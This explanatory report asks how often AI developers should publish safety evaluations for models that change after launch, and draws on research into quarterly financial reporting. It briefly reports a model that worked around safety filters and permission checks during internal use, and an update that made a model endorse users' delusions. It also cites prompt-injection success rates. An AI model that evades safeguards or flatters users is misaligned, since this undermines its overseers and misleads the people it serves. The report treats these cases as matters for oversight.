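# How often AI companies should report safety evaluations for models that keep changing

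## What a safety report covers, and how models change between reports

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. They usually publish at launch, when they release a model to the public under a new name or version number. They then keep changing the model, often without renaming it, so within weeks the published results may no longer describe the model people are using. There is no consensus on how often companies should report, and regulators of company accounts have argued over a similar question for decades.

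### Safety evaluations and system cards

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. On its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes several that it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, cheap model. In one, the model worked as a coding agent, writing and running code on its own, and received 61 requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests for malware, ten times each. It refused 84.3% of them, compared with 66.6% for its predecessor. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on that test, so Anthropic also included 61 sensitive but legitimate requests, and Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of those. Another test measured prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded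 83.2% of the time against the older model and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also tests ability, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It treats Haiku 5.5 as able to do this and adds filters for that reason.

A safety report is any document in which a developer states results of this kind and what it concludes from them. The report published with a model's launch is called a system card, or a model card by some developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers catastrophic risks, hacking, the handling of harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran the tests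 before release, most of them in-house, and used the final snapshot (a copy of the model from one point in training) unless the card notes otherwise. The card also contains judgements that no single score can settle. For example, Anthropic changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended behaviour from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

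Outsiders can check only part of this. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the card for the preceding version in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. Simula found similar practices across the industry. So when a model changes, the public often has to wait for the developer to run the tests again.

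### How a model changes after launch

Further training is the most direct way to change a model. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to better recognise distress in users, without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also list updates to the style or tone of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. These models kept their names too.

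A change of style may usually be harmless, but training can also affect behavior the developer did not mean to change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The researchers used bad examples on purpose, so the result does not show that a tone update will do the same. A more relevant example is an ordinary product update to OpenAI's o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags, and OpenAI withdrew the update in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it.

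New tools change what a model can do without any retraining. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that on 23 March some subscribers became able to let Claude operate their computers, opening files and clicking through whatever was on the screen. On 7 July Claude became able to send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365. On the same prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 0.2% of the time when it was coding and 24.4% of the time when it was operating a computer through its screen. A developer that has tested a model only for coding faces a different safety problem once it lets the model operate a computer, even though the model itself is the same.

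Some safety results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with this largely by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, and left retraining for future releases. A later edit to that prompt could bring the problem back.

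Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as filters that detect a dangerous subject and block the answer or pass the question to a weaker model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a single model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company loosened Fable 5's biology filters on 7 August 2026 to stop blocking innocent questions. In its own testing, this cut the number of questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Only a new safety evaluation can show whether more of the dangerous questions now get through as well. Developers sometimes amend a card for such changes. Two days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic revised the card because it had altered a safeguard against using the model to build rival AI systems.

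The last thing that can change is how much computing a model does for each answer. Many current models reason at length before they reply, and they generally do better with more time. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings. It also shortened a third by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. The amount of computing can also be the main difference between two products. In June 2025 OpenAI launched o3-pro, a version of its o3 model designed to think longer. It referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details because, it said, the underlying model was the same.

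These changes can be hard to spot, even for the company that makes them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three that degraded its programming tool in spring 2026. A lower default effort lasted from 4 March to 7 April. A bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. An instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing, lasted from 16 to 20 April. Users complained, but the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop from the instruction. These changes affected code quality rather than safety, but a safety evaluation can miss a change in the same way, and users are less likely to notice that a model has become slightly easier to misuse than that it has become forgetful.

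### The pace of launches

New models come out often, even without counting changes of this kind. The table lists Anthropic's public launches in 2026 up to 9 November, the first eleven of which appear in its release notes. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are its large, medium and small models, and Fable and Mythos are names for its most capable class.

| Launch | Date in 2026 | Days since previous launch |
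|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 58 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Fable 5 (with Mythos 5) | 9 June | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 9 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 33 |

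That is twelve launches at an average of 25 days apart, excluding Mythos Preview, which went only to selected organisations in April. This average slightly overstates the pace because it mixes several lines of models. Within the Opus line, the gaps were 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. An Opus model was therefore the newest in its line for about two months, less than a financial quarter.

### Three kinds of cadence, and three tests for them

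A cadence is the rule that sets when reports are due. It can be based on the calendar (such as every quarter), on launches, or on an event trigger, which is a specified change or incident that makes a report due regardless of the date.

All three rules appear in the companies' own safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The clauses it quotes cover when a company must run evaluations, not when it must publish them, but the choice of rule is the same. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems quarterly, and sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Google DeepMind assessed risk at the first external deployment of a new model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. OpenAI's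 policy also covered significant changes in how it deployed an existing model, such as major new features, if they meant its earlier findings no longer reasonably applied. Amazon promised to re-evaluate before major updates that could meaningfully enhance a model's capabilities. Most of these policies combine rules, and the triggers leave someone at the company to decide what counts as "major" or "material". Google DeepMind's and Amazon's triggers also depend on capability, so they would probably not cover an update that made a model behave worse without making it more able.

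One test of a reporting cadence is timeliness, or how soon a change shows up in a report. Another is resistance to gaming. If reports are due only at launches, a company can release a substantial change as an update without reporting it. If they are due on known dates, it can hold back a risky change until the day after a report is due. If they depend on a trigger, it can interpret the trigger narrowly. All of this can happen without bad faith, because a busy product team will drift towards whatever causes less paperwork.

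The remaining test is comparability, the extent to which two reports measure the same thing in the same way, so that a difference between their results is meaningful. Anthropic measured how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views. Without standing instructions, it did so 41.4% of the time, compared with 45.7% for its predecessor. On claude.ai, with the company's instructions in place, the figures were 60.2% and 52.9%. The new model therefore did worse than the old one in the first setting and better in the second. If a report gave the new model's 41.4% one quarter and its 60.2% the next, it would show a large improvement even though the model had not changed. Labeling the test conditions helps prevent this. The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* labels scores by computing effort and by whether safeguards were on. It also includes a note that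 each company's scores on one cybersecurity benchmark come from different tasks, which makes comparing companies on it close to meaningless.

Keeping the tests fixed is only a partial remedy, because tests become less useful as models improve. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic classed its result on one test of political influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for it to distinguish between them. A developer in that position has to either keep a less informative test or replace it and lose direct comparison with earlier results.

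### How long a change waits

For reports on a calendar, timeliness comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer reports every T days and publishes each report L days after the period ends. The end of the period is the coverage date, the date up to which the report claims to be complete. If a change is equally likely to fall on any day of the period, it waits on average half the period for the coverage date, and then L more days for publication:

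average delay = T/2 + L

A change made on the last day of a period is reported L days later, and one made on the first day is reported nearly T + L days later. The results below assume that L is 30 days.

| Reports | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | about 45 days | about 60 days |
| Quarterly | about 76 days | about 121 days |
| Six-monthly | about 121 days | about 212 days |

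The lag L between the coverage date and publication deserves as much attention as the reporting period. Moving from quarterly to monthly reports cuts the average delay by about 30 days, but it means running the evaluations three times as often. A company could get the same reduction by publishing quarterly reports on the coverage date, which would require running the evaluations faster.

The formula assumes that the change is still in effect on the report's coverage date. If a report describes only the model on that date, a change that lasts D days (fewer than T) has a D/T chance of being in effect then. For a four-day fault, that is about 13% with monthly reports and 4% with quarterly ones. Of the three Claude Code problems, two were present on 31 March, the end of a quarter, and the third began and ended in April. A report that must list everything that happened during the period would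 also include changes that had ended, provided that the developer noticed them.

### Models M and N

An invented model, M, makes it possible to set different rules against the same events. Its stronger successor is N.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | M launches |
| 12 March | The developer retrains M to change its tone, under the same name |
| 1 May | Staff begin to use N inside the company |
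| 15 May | M gains web browsing and tools for running code |
| 3 June | A faulty update makes M endorse users' delusions |
| 7 June | The developer withdraws the update |
| 25 July | N launches |

The June fault is a simplified version of what happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. N's first 85 days are an internal deployment, meaning the model is used inside the company that built it. The timeline includes this period because things can go wrong during internal use too. In its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task.

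If reports are quarterly with a 30-day lag, and each describes the models as they stand on the coverage date, the March retraining appears on 30 April, after 49 days. The May tools appear on 30 July, after 76 days. The June fault never appears, because it was gone 23 days before the quarter ended. N appears on 30 July only if the rule covers internal models, and by then the public has had it for five days.

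## When American companies moved from annual to quarterly accounts, 1950 to 1970

A reporting schedule may change how managers run a company, because they know when the next figures are due and how investors are likely to read them. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where companies moved from annual to six-monthly to quarterly accounts in the middle of the twentieth century. They switched at different times, so researchers can compare companies that had just switched with companies that had reported quarterly for years.

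### How the rules changed

From about 1900, the New York Stock Exchange required annual accounts in its listing agreements, the contracts that companies sign to have their shares traded there. In 1923 it began requiring newly listed companies to publish quarterly accounts, and by the mid-1950s 90% of its active domestic companies did so, according to *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017). The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges resisted requiring quarterly accounts until 1962 because they worried that some companies would find them too burdensome and leave for the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares without an exchange.

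The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, took a less direct route to quarterly reporting. It required annual reports from the mid-1930s and, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney, quarterly reports from some companies starting in 1946. The quarterly form, Form 9-K, covered only gross sales and operating revenues. The SEC abolished it in October 1953, during a review of which requirements it could drop without materially harming the public interest (Federal Register, 1953). In a speech three months later, SEC commissioner Armstrong (1954) said the form was dropped because business had short-term and seasonal swings and because a company's net earnings often moved in the opposite direction to its sales. The second reason is an objection to reporting sales alone more than to reporting quarterly, since a sales figure that rises while profit falls will mislead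 investors however often it is reported.

In 1955 the SEC introduced six-monthly reports. It reused the name of an earlier form, Form 9-K, but companies now used the form to report condensed profit and loss figures, due 45 days after the first half of the year. They reported important events, such as a large acquisition, separately on Form 8-K, which had no fixed filing date.

An SEC study group led by the commissioner Francis Wheat found both forms inadequate. *Registration and Reporting Under the ’34 Act* (1969), a chapter of the group's report, complained that investors could see a company's debts only once a year, sometimes after "certain cosmetic procedures". The stock exchanges already made companies publish quarterly figures, but set such low standards that the figures ranged from extremely useful to uninformative. Accountants and finance executives told the group that condensed quarterly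 accounts were entirely feasible for every company then filing the six-monthly form.

The group's criticism of Form 8-K is particularly relevant to event triggers. Investment professionals said they rarely looked at these reports, many of which contained a single item of little value. Anyone can notice a missing quarterly report, but 8-Ks came at no set time, so when a company filed nothing, SEC staff had no routine way of knowing whether it had failed to report something or had nothing to report.

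The group therefore recommended replacing both with a new quarterly report, Form 10-Q, due 45 days after the end of each quarter. The fourth-quarter report would have no financial section because the annual report covers that period. The figures would not need an audit, but to keep them comparable, a company would have to use the same accounting methods as in its last annual report or explain and reconcile any material difference. The group kept one event-based deadline, which was 10 days for reporting significant purchases or sales of assets. It also wanted to cut the deadline for annual reports from 120 days to 90. It rejected the idea of updating everything in a prospectus, the long document that accompanies a share offering, every month or even every quarter, because it thought this impracticable. Under its recommendations, companies would describe their business more fully once a year,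 report earnings every quarter and report major deals within days.

The SEC adopted Form 10-Q in October 1970, for quarters ending after 31 December, and kept Form 8-K alongside it. The SEC still requires quarterly reports, although it proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let companies file every six months instead.

### Why frequent reports might make managers short-sighted

*How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012) works out the conditions under which quarterly reports can cause short-termism, the habit of giving up long-run value to make the next report look better. People in business often complain that quarterly reports have this effect, but it isn't obvious why they should. A company that turns down a valuable project is worth less, and investors who understand this should mark down its shares immediately.

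In their model, a company can invest nothing or choose between a short-term and a long-term project that cost the same. The long-term project is worth more in good conditions and in bad ones, but the short-term project tends to bring in more cash at first. Some shareholders will sell after the first period and the rest after the second, and nobody knows yet who will sell when. The manager is completely loyal to these shareholders and tries to maximise what they can expect to receive:

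α × price after period 1 + (1 − α) × price after period 2

Here α is the probability that a shareholder sells early, so a high α means impatient shareholders. Impatience does damage only when investors can see the cash but not which project the manager chose. If they could see the project, the early price would already reflect the later profits, and even someone about to sell would want the long-term project. When they see only the cash, a weak first period could mean a good project that needs time or a bad business, and investors lower the price because they cannot tell which. Less frequent reports prevent this misreading because investors do not see the weak early figure.

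Some invented numbers show how this works. A manager chooses between two projects that cost the same:

| Project | Pays in period 1 | Pays in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose that the company reports after each period and that investors add each unit of unexpected early profit to the share price, or subtract each unit of shortfall. The manager gives weight w to this early price and weight 1 − w to the total the project pays. Compared with A, project B raises the early price by 5 and lowers the total by 2. The manager therefore chooses B when

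5w > 2(1 − w)

which means when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If the company reports only after both periods, investors have no early profit to react to. The early price is then the same for both projects, and the manager chooses A for any w below 1.

This happens even when investors correctly expect the manager to choose B. An early profit of 5 then doesn't surprise them and leaves the price unchanged, while a profit of 0 lowers it by 5. The price still differs by 5 between the projects, so a manager with w above 0.29 still chooses B. Investors value the project at 10 from the start, so the manager gains nothing from the choice. Kraft and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts sensibly and both end up worse off. Managers and investors would all prefer A, but a manager cannot credibly promise to choose it.

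In the same model, early reports help by discouraging projects that lose money. A hypothetical project C, for example, loses 4 in the first period and earns nothing afterwards. If investors know only that the company has invested in something, they might add 3 to the share price, the average value of such investments. The manager then gains from going ahead with C when 3w exceeds 4(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 0.57. An early report would reveal the loss to investors, so the manager would no longer gain from C.

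The early report that pushes a manager from A to B would therefore also stop C. Gigler and colleagues derive conditions under which more frequent reporting is worthwhile and conditions under which it is not, so the theory does not settle which effect is larger in practice. They cite a 2005 laboratory experiment in which Bhojraj and Libby varied reporting frequency and share-price pressure for experienced corporate financial managers. The managers became short-sighted when frequent reports were combined with intense price pressure.

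### What happened to investment

Kraft and colleagues looked for the effect in real companies. They used records that earlier researchers had collected from the business publisher Moody's, showing how often companies on the New York and American exchanges reported between 1950 and 1973. They found 937 cases in which a company began reporting more often. Companies that volunteer to do so may differ from the rest, so the main analysis covers the 545 cases in which a company had little choice. Of these, 148 were switches to six-monthly accounts in or after 1955, when the SEC began to require them. The other 397 were switches to quarterly accounts. Some were made under pressure from the American Stock Exchange around 1962, and others under the SEC's 1970 rule or in the three years before it.

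The researchers paired each of these companies with one of similar size in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly. They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group hit by a new rule with the change in a similar group that was not:

effect = (after − before, switchers) − (after − before, controls)

The comparison covers up to five years on either side of the switch, excluding the year of the switch. Subtracting the controls' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The calculation also adjusts for each company's usual level of investment and for economic conditions in its home state each year. In the simplest version, yearly capital spending rose by 0.7% of total assets among the controls and fell by 1.2% among the switchers, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1.9% of total assets.

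| Yearly investment, as a share of total assets | Average | Change after more frequent reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 8.9% | down 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points |
| Growth in net fixed assets | 4.8% | down 1.5 percentage points |

The growth in net fixed assets also counts buildings and equipment that a company gains by buying other companies, and subtracts asset sales and depreciation. Capital spending fell by about a fifth of its average, a large change for a reporting rule to cause. For a company with $22 million of assets, the median in the sample, the drop is about $400,000 a year.

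The fall in capital spending also lasted, at 1.6 points in the first two years after the switch and 1.9 points in the next three. Before the switch, these companies had been investing about 1.4 points more than the controls, which already reported quarterly. Afterwards the two groups hardly differed.

The method assumes that investment in the groups would have moved in parallel if the rules had stayed the same. Kraft and colleagues checked the two years before each switch and found no sign that the groups were already moving apart. Something else could have depressed investment among the switchers, but it would have had to do so around 1955, 1962 and 1970. The result also held under several changes to the method. The fall in capital spending was 2.4 points when the researchers kept only companies that switched after the SEC's rules came in, and 1.4 points when they allowed for yearly conditions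 in each of 48 industries.

The main estimate pools companies that moved to six-monthly accounts with companies that moved to quarterly ones, so it cannot show whether going from two reports a year to four does more or less harm than going from one to two.

### Short-termism or less waste?

Kraft and colleagues found that the companies' return on assets, meaning profit divided by assets, fell along with their investment. This suggests that managers weren't just cutting waste. If more frequent reports had led managers to stop building factories that nobody needed, the companies should have produced about as much as before from fewer assets, and their return on assets should have risen.

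| Change compared with controls | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | down 0.4 points | down 1.4 points |
| Sales per dollar of assets | down $0.08 | down $0.12 |
| Yearly sales growth | down 4.9 points | down 5.8 points |

Most of the changes in the first two years are too small to tell apart from chance. The later fall in return on assets is the most informative figure, because lower investment should by itself push the ratio up. The fall in sales growth is weaker evidence about waste, because a company that stops adding factories may grow more slowly whether or not the factories were worth building.

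Some of the decline in performance might have happened without the switch. Before switching, these companies had a return on assets 1.7 points higher than the controls and sales growth 5.1 points faster, and unusually good results tend to fade. The performance estimates, unlike those for investment, do not adjust for changes in a company's size, debt or growth prospects.

A further test compares industries by how quickly investment pays off. Managers worried about the next few reports should cut investment most where the rewards come late, while managers cutting waste would have no particular reason to do so. For each industry, the researchers estimated the share of an investment's six-year profit that arrived in the first year, which averaged 26%. In industries with slow payoffs, investment fell by 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the measure and the industry classification. In industries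 with quick payoffs, it fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

This is good evidence for short-termism, though less decisive than it first looks. Under the finer industry classification, the gap between the two estimates for capital spending is 1.7 points, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) of about 1.5 points. The gap for growth in net fixed assets is more convincing, at 2.9 points with a standard error of about 1.4. Both standard errors are rough calculations from the published results and treat the estimates as independent.

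The researchers also checked short-term assets, such as cash, inventories and customers' unpaid bills. Short-sighted managers have no reason to cut these, and they did not clearly fall. But the standard error was again about 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a fall as large as the one in capital spending. Kraft and colleagues conclude that short-termism explains at least part of the drop in investment. That seems right, but their tests do not show how much of the drop it explains.

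### What investors gained

More frequent reports also helped the companies that published them. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012) studied the same period in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* and found that more frequent reporting reduced information asymmetry, where some people know materially more than others about the thing reported on. It also reduced the cost of equity, the yearly return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. Investors usually pay less for a share when they fear that others know more than they do, so better information makes it cheaper for a company to raise money.

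Even a small change in the cost of equity can matter. A hypothetical share that pays $1 a year indefinitely would be worth $10 if shareholders demanded a 10% return, and about $10.53 if they demanded 9.5%.

Investment fell even though more frequent reporting made capital cheaper. Kraft and colleagues explain that frequent reports lower the return investors demand for any given set of expected profits, but also lead investors to expect too little from projects that pay off slowly after a few poor quarters. A manager who fears this second reaction may turn down a slow project despite the cheaper capital. Something similar seems to happen when companies first sell shares to the public. They gain access to cheaper capital but, according to research the paper cites, invest less than before.

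Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007), in *The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings*, studied the same switches. As Kraft and colleagues summarise it, they found little evidence that requiring quarterly reports made share prices reflect accounting information sooner. One possible reason is that investors were already learning much of the news from company announcements or the trade press. The delay formula for safety reports, T/2 + L, gives the wait for a report, but people can learn the news sooner if they have other ways to find out. An extra report is most useful when they have no other way.

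### How far the results hold today

The companies in this research were small, and their investors had no internet and far fewer sources of information between reports than investors have today. A modern investor who sees a weak quarter can look for an explanation in a conference call or an analyst's note, which might make a misreading less likely. But analysts' forecasts also give managers another short-term target. Kraft and colleagues suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound on the effect today if changes since 1970 have only made investors and managers more focused on short-term share prices. That is a big assumption, which they cannot test with their data.

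Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional* notes that the modern Form 10-Q requires more than the old six-monthly form, including financial statements with footnotes and several written disclosures. These could help investors understand a poor quarter, but they also make each report more expensive to produce. Investment figures from the 1950s and 1960s would understate that cost.

The research measured what happened when companies began to report more often, so its results may not apply in reverse. A company that now dropped two of its quarterly reports might not start investing more, because its investors would be used to quarterly figures and might take their absence as a bad sign. Later rule changes in Europe and Singapore provide more direct evidence on the effects of reporting less often.

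The original study also left out research and development, which is probably the long-term spending that matters most to a technology company. The figures were missing for more than 80% of its observations. *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft, Tian, Zhang and Zuo, 2020) instead used patents to measure what research produced. It compared companies whose reporting frequency changed with matched companies whose frequency stayed the same, and found that more frequent reporting significantly reduced innovation. This strengthens the case that frequent reporting encourages short-termism, since patents reflect a very different kind of investment from factories. But the paper relies on the same American transition, so it does little to show that the effect persists.

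More recent evidence comes from investors. In 2004 the SEC began requiring American mutual funds to disclose their holdings every quarter instead of every six months. Agarwal, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Mutual Fund Transparency and Corporate Myopia*, found that innovation then declined at companies in which the affected funds held more of the shares, although the companies' own reporting schedule had not changed. A fund manager who must disclose holdings twice as often has more reason to avoid a company that will look like a bad investment for the next year or two, and the company's managers apparently respond to that.

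## When Britain, the EU and Singapore changed the rule

The American companies in the early studies had to publish figures, whereas the quarterly requirement that the European Union introduced in 2007 allowed a few paragraphs of text. Britain dropped this requirement in 2014. Starting in 2003, Singapore required companies above a certain size to publish full quarterly accounts, but it exempted most of them in 2020. These changes help to show whether the harm that Kraft and colleagues found in America came from how often companies reported or from what they reported. They also show what companies did once they could report less often.

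### A quarterly report without accounts

Before 2007, British public companies published accounts twice a year. They also had to announce important news as it arose, and regulators encouraged them to issue trading statements, which are short updates on sales and similar figures. According to *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, the European Commission had spent a decade trying to introduce quarterly accounts. Several governments, including Britain's, objected, and in 2004 the EU settled on a compromise called the interim management statement. Companies had to publish one in each half of the year, as well as their annual and half-yearly accounts, so investors received four reports a year.

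The statement had to explain the period's important events and transactions and their effect on the company's finances. It also had to give "a general description" of the company's financial position and performance, but it did not need a balance sheet or a profit figure. In the United States, the SEC requires full financial statements every quarter, and an independent accountant must review them. Auditors rarely looked at the British statements. Investors who lost money because of a false statement could claim damages only if a manager knew it was false, was reckless or dishonestly hid something.

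*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019), the fullest study of the British change, examines the quarterly reports of 100 randomly chosen companies with financial years ending in 2010. The percentages it gives add up to 97%.

| Contents of the quarterly report | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Income statement and balance sheet | 10% |
| One of the two | 2% |
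| Sales and earnings figures, but no financial statements | 2% |
| Other figures, such as industry measures | 47% |
| Text only, such as a confirmation of the annual forecast | 36% |

The average report was five pages long, and the shortest was a single page.

Some companies had reported quarterly by choice before 2007, and their reports became less informative under the new rule. In 2005, 52% of them gave both sales and earnings, but by 2010 only 19% did. Nallareddy and colleagues suggest that these companies took the regulator's acceptance of plain text as permission to publish less. The decline began before 2007, and there is no comparison group, so the rule may explain only part of it. Still, a low minimum can become the norm when a regulator sets a reporting date but leaves the contents open.

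Even statements with little detail gave investors some information. Rahman, Schleicher and Walker (2013), whose work the British study reviews, found unusual price movements and trading on the days companies published them. The direction of the price movement also helped predict the change in annual earnings.

### Why Europe dropped the requirement

In 2012 the economist John Kay reviewed British share markets for the government and concluded that short-termism was a problem. He blamed it mainly on declining trust and misaligned incentives among the many people between savers and companies. Ending mandatory quarterly reports was the eleventh of his 17 recommendations. Others included phasing out companies' forecasts of their own earnings and clarifying the legal duties of people who manage others' money.

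The EU removed the quarterly reporting requirement from its directive in 2013. The European Commission wanted to reduce paperwork and encourage long-term investment, and it argued that half-yearly accounts and the duty to announce important news already protected investors. A lawyer at a prominent British firm told Nallareddy and colleagues that quarterly reports were an "easy and a symbolic" target, because legislating on the behaviour of directors and fund managers would have been much harder. Member states had until November 2015 to act, and Britain ended its requirement a year early, in November 2014.

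### What changed in Britain

Nallareddy and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies that began quarterly reporting because of the rule with companies that had already done so voluntarily. The longer of their two publications used 4,079 yearly observations from 2005 to 2010, including 2,912 from companies that the rule had caused to switch. They checked each company's reporting by hand because the commercial databases filled in missing quarters by splitting half-yearly figures. A half-year profit of £10 million would appear as two quarterly profits of £5 million, even if the company had published neither.

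They looked at four measures of investment: capital spending, fixed assets, research and development, and intangible assets such as patents. After 2007, capital spending fell by about 1% of total assets among the switchers, and net fixed assets fell by 4%. But investment also fell among the voluntary reporters, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The drop that Kraft and colleagues found in America was.

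The financial crisis began just as the rule took effect, so the researchers repeated the analysis with 2011 to 2013 in place of 2008 to 2010. They also looked separately at biotechnology and oil companies, where investment takes a long time to pay off. Neither test found an effect. A third test, limited to companies that published sales and earnings, also found none, but it could easily have missed a large effect because only about 4% of the switchers (roughly 20 of 515) published those figures.

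Analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors, paid more attention after the change. Between 2007 and 2009, the average number following a switcher rose from 2.79 to 3.39. The average for voluntary reporters rose more, from 3.77 to 4.78, so the new rule cannot account for all of the increase. The switchers' reports may have drawn analysts to whole industries, or something else may have brought more analysts into the British market.

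Nallareddy and colleagues also conclude that analysts' forecasts improved for the switchers, but the evidence for this is weak. They measured the error as

error = actual earnings − forecast earnings

This number falls when analysts become more optimistic, whether or not they become more accurate. The size of the error, ignoring its direction, is a better measure of accuracy, and it did not clearly change. The fall in the first measure was also only marginally significant.

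Few companies stopped quarterly reporting after Britain dropped the requirement. By the end of 2015, 45 of the 471 companies in the sample had stopped, just under 10%. Most were small companies that did not publish forecasts, and many were in energy or utilities, where investments last for decades. One large exception was National Grid, which runs electricity and gas networks and announced in 2015 that it would stop, according to IR Impact's *Quarterly reporting* (2015). Many energy companies were also losing money that year, so some may have wanted fewer occasions to report bad news.

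Pozen and colleagues discuss why so many other companies kept reporting quarterly. Companies already had the staff and systems to produce the reports, and they could make them as short as they liked. Some feared that investors would take stopping as a bad sign. Others had American competitors that reported quarterly, or preferred a planned announcement to a series of unplanned ones.

The companies that stopped lost analysts, and the researchers found no significant change in their investment. The investment result deserves little weight, because the test covered only 45 companies and compared one year before with one year after. Few companies could have planned and paid for a major project in that time.

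### Moving profit from one quarter to the next

Managers who expect to miss a target can change what the accounts say or change what the company does. The latter is called real earnings management, and it includes offering discounts to bring sales forward or postponing research to save money this quarter. An invented company shows how it works. It normally sells 100 units a quarter at $10 each. A unit costs $6 to make, and the company spends $200 a quarter on research, so its profit is

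100 × ($10 − $6) − $200 = $200

Investors expect $200. In the first quarter, demand falls to 90 units and the company is heading for a profit of $160. The manager closes the gap in two steps:

1. In the last week of March, the company offers $1 off to customers who were planning to buy in April. It sells them 10 units at $9, which adds $30.
2. It postpones $10 of research until April, which adds the remaining $10.

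The company reports $200 and meets its target. In the second quarter demand returns to normal, but the company has already sold 10 of the usual 100 units and the research bill is now $210. The profit is 90 × $4 − $210 = $150.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | $160 | $200 | $360 |
| Sales and spending moved | $200 | $150 | $350 |

The company has given away $10 in discounts, plus whatever it lost by delaying the research. The manager also starts the second quarter with a gap of $50 instead of $40, and so has a stronger reason to do the same thing again in June.

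If this company reported only every six months, moving profit from April to March would be pointless, because both months fall in the same report. The manager could still move profit from July to June. Halving the number of reports therefore halves the opportunities for this trick, but does not remove the temptation at each one.

A factory can also raise its reported profit by making more than it can sell, even though the extra units cost money to make. If it has $300 of fixed costs and makes and sells 100 units, it deducts the full $300 from its profit. If it makes 150 units and sells 100, it assigns $2 of the fixed costs to each unit and deducts only $200. The other $100 stays in the value of the unsold stock until someone buys it.

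Stricter accounting rules may push managers towards real earnings management, because auditors can challenge a doubtful accounting estimate but have no obvious grounds to challenge a discount. *The real business effects of quarterly reporting* (Ernstberger, Link and Vogler, 2011) cites research that found many American companies shifted towards it after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened accounting rules.

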